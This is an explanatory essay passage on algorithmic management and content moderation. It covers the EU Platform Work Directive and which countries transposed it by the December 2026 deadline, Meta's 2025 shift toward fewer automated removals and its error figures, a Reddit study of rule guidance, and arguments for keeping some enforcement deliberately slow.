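The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive, requires platforms to tell freelancers and drivers what automated systems monitor, which main factors affect decisions and how much weight each one has. Platforms must also tell them the grounds for suspending or closing an account. Workers must receive this information by their first working day and again before any change that affects working conditions. Under these rules, a platform like TalentFinder, which hid its scoring formula, would almost certainly have to tell its freelancers more, though it might not have to publish the exact formula.

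The directive also bars platforms from processing workers' private conversations, collecting data about them when they aren't working or offering to work, and using data to predict who will join a strike. In 2020, a court in Bologna ruled that Deliveroo's system had unlawfully reduced riders' access to shifts when they missed work, even if they were ill or on strike (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*). A rider who worked with a fever to protect her future shifts would have been giving up time off that the law allowed.

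Under the directive, only a human may decide to suspend or close an account. The platform must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect and answer a request for review within two weeks. These rights to reasons and review don't cover people who count as "business users" under an earlier EU law on online platforms. A driver who lives on the €600 a week he makes from a platform could lose €1,200 while he waits for an answer, although the directive lets workers seek compensation if a platform violates their rights.

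Human decisions can still be bad, as Anthony's phone fine in Queensland showed. But the directive requires platforms to employ enough trained people to oversee their systems and to give them the authority to overrule the software, which might prevent some such mistakes.

Telling workers how a system works may also confirm their fears. Simet and Bacciarelli of Human Rights Watch report that drivers in a dozen countries told the organization they had accepted unsafe rides because refusing could lower their ratings and put their accounts at risk. If refusals do count against drivers, a clear notice saying so is unlikely to encourage them to refuse. The platform would have to stop penalizing those refusals. The directive forbids platforms to use automated systems in ways that endanger the health and safety of workers with employee status.

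### Which countries met the deadline

Only four EU countries put the directive into national law by the deadline of December 2, 2026, as Stawiska (2026) reported in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*. They were Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia, according to Haász (2026) in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre*. Malta and Cyprus already had laws giving platform workers employment status, and Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had met parts of the directive.

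The directive required countries to have their laws in force by December 2. Lithuania's parliament passed its law on December 1, by 93 votes to 3 with 10 abstentions, according to ELTA's *Seimas pritarė siūlymams, kaip gerinti darbo platformose sąlygas*. This explains why Simet and Bacciarelli, writing the same day, counted three countries. But the changes for Lithuanian workers start in January, according to the headline of 15min's *Nuo sausio*. So four countries had adopted a law by the deadline, but at most three had one in force.

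Germany was among eight countries that hadn't published a draft. In September its upper house, the Bundesrat, had asked the government for a bill, according to Eurofound's *Germany advances transposition of the EU Platform Work Directive* (2026).

It is too early for anyone to have measured how workers respond. Researchers could use the delays as a natural experiment, comparing drivers in countries that adopted the rules early with drivers in countries that adopted them late. They would need to know how often drivers in both groups turned down rides, contested bad ratings or took sick days before the rules changed. Counting closed accounts would show whether platforms had become more lenient, but not whether workers felt freer to refuse a dangerous job.

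### Meta removes less

Meta tried a more direct remedy in January 2025, when it announced that it would require much higher confidence from its software before removing a post. In *More Speech and Fewer Mistakes* (2025), Joel Kaplan, the company's head of global affairs, wrote that Meta had removed millions of pieces of content a day in December 2024. This was less than 1 percent of everything people posted, but he thought one or two in every ten removals may have been mistakes. For less serious violations, Meta would now generally wait for a user to report a post before acting.

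By Kaplan's figures, fewer than 20 in every 10,000 posts were wrongly removed. Even a risk of 10 in 10,000, if it were the same for everyone, would have given a person who posted 500 times a year a 39 percent chance of losing at least one acceptable post in that year. People who wrote about war, sex or racism presumably faced a higher risk.

Meta had tightened its automated enforcement in October 2023, after the Hamas attack on Israel, by temporarily lowering the confidence its software needed before removing content from Israel and Gaza. The Oversight Board found that this led to drastic removal of posts that broke no rule, and warned that such unexplained changes can have a chilling effect. The Board didn't measure that effect, which would have been hard to do because a war also changes what people want to post.

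In its report for the first quarter of 2025, Meta said that enforcement mistakes in the United States had fallen by about half since the previous quarter. Part of that fall would have happened even if its software had not become more accurate. If a platform removes 1,000 posts, 150 of them wrongly, and then halves its removals, it will make 75 mistakes at the same error rate. Users are still better off because fewer of them lose a lawful post, but the platform also leaves up more posts that break its rules.

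Meta's own figures show only a small rise in abuse. Bullying and harassment rose from 0.06–0.07 percent of content views on Facebook to 0.07–0.08 percent, and violent and graphic content rose from 0.06–0.07 percent to about 0.09 percent. These estimates cover only what Meta's rules forbid. Meta loosened its hate speech rules in the same announcement, so some insults that used to count as violations no longer do.

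People who felt targeted gave a much bleaker account. The campaign groups UltraViolet, GLAAD and All Out surveyed about 7,000 users for *Make Meta Safe* (2025). One in six said they had experienced gender-based or sexual violence on Meta's platforms, and 77 percent said they felt less safe expressing themselves freely. The groups opposed Meta's decision, and their respondents weren't a random sample, so the survey can't show how much abuse increased. It also doesn't contradict Meta's figures, because a few more abusive posts in every 10,000 views could make little difference to most users and still drive some of the people targeted off the platform.

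Neither Meta nor the campaign groups measured whether people who had been holding back began to post again. Some may have stayed quiet because they hadn't heard about the change, or because they feared other users more than the software. When X hid who liked posts, likes for risky accounts didn't detectably rise, which is another reason not to assume that people return once a threat goes away. Meta could have tested whether its users returned by raising the threshold for a random half of its communities, telling their members, and counting posts and abuse in both halves. Because it changed its rules and its enforcement together, even its own records may not be enough to separate their effects.

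### What disclosure gives away

Platforms often object that people who want to break a rule can use an explanation to get around it. The Reddit experiment offers some support for this, since guidance sharply reduced removals by AutoModerator but not by human moderators. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues suspect that some users learned which word had triggered the message, disguised it and got their post past the bot, leaving a human moderator to catch it. Among people who submitted posts, moderators removed 17.7 percent more from those with guidance. This could also be because the people who still posted with guidance in place were more active and had more posts to remove.

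Even so, users with guidance had fewer posts removed overall, and other users reported them less often. The guidance apparently did more to help people follow the rule than to help the few who wanted to evade it. Spammers might respond very differently, and the researchers recommend keeping AutoModerator for people acting in bad faith.

Platforms can also disclose a rule without disclosing how they detect violations. A user needs to know that a subreddit bans tech support questions, but not which words trigger a warning. Reddit's guidance works roughly this way, because people see a rule only when their draft triggers it. This is harder when the measurement is itself the rule, as with a freelancer's score. Freelancers who know how much each factor counts can improve their work or game the score, as they did on FindWork, so the platform has to design a score that is harder to game.

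### Keeping some enforcement slow

Hartzog, Conti and colleagues (2015), in *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement*, argue for deliberately keeping automated systems somewhat inefficient. Lawmakers wrote many rules on the assumption that the police would miss or forgive most violations. A machine that catches everyone makes the same rule much harsher without a vote to change it. They propose that when one part of enforcement becomes more efficient, another part should stay slow, for example by having a person make each decision.

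If an officer had to spend five minutes checking each of the 9,990 cars that the hypothetical speed camera flagged in a month, the work would take about 830 hours. A town with one officer working 160 hours a month could check only 1,920 cars, so it would have to decide which cases mattered most and might ignore drivers who were barely over the limit. The officer might also notice some of the 990 flagged cars that hadn't been speeding.

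Inefficiency has drawbacks too. An officer with too many cases may let off people he likes, or people chosen at random, which would make enforcement harder to predict. Drivers can also learn when they won't be fined, as they seem to have done on Italian roads where the authorities issued fines only at certain hours. People may stay afraid even when there are fewer penalties. A foreign student who worries about deportation may not be reassured to hear that officials are working through a backlog. Delays after a penalty also hurt innocent people, such as a driver who has lost his account and is waiting for someone to read his appeal.

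A legislature that wants more leniency can write it openly into the rule, with a higher threshold, a smaller fine or a warning for the first violation. Fresno's council did this when it relaxed its watering rules and lowered the fines, but it also chose less efficient enforcement by returning the job to its inspectors. The randomized experiment had ended months before these changes, so it can't show which of them, if any, led careful households to water as much as the law allowed.
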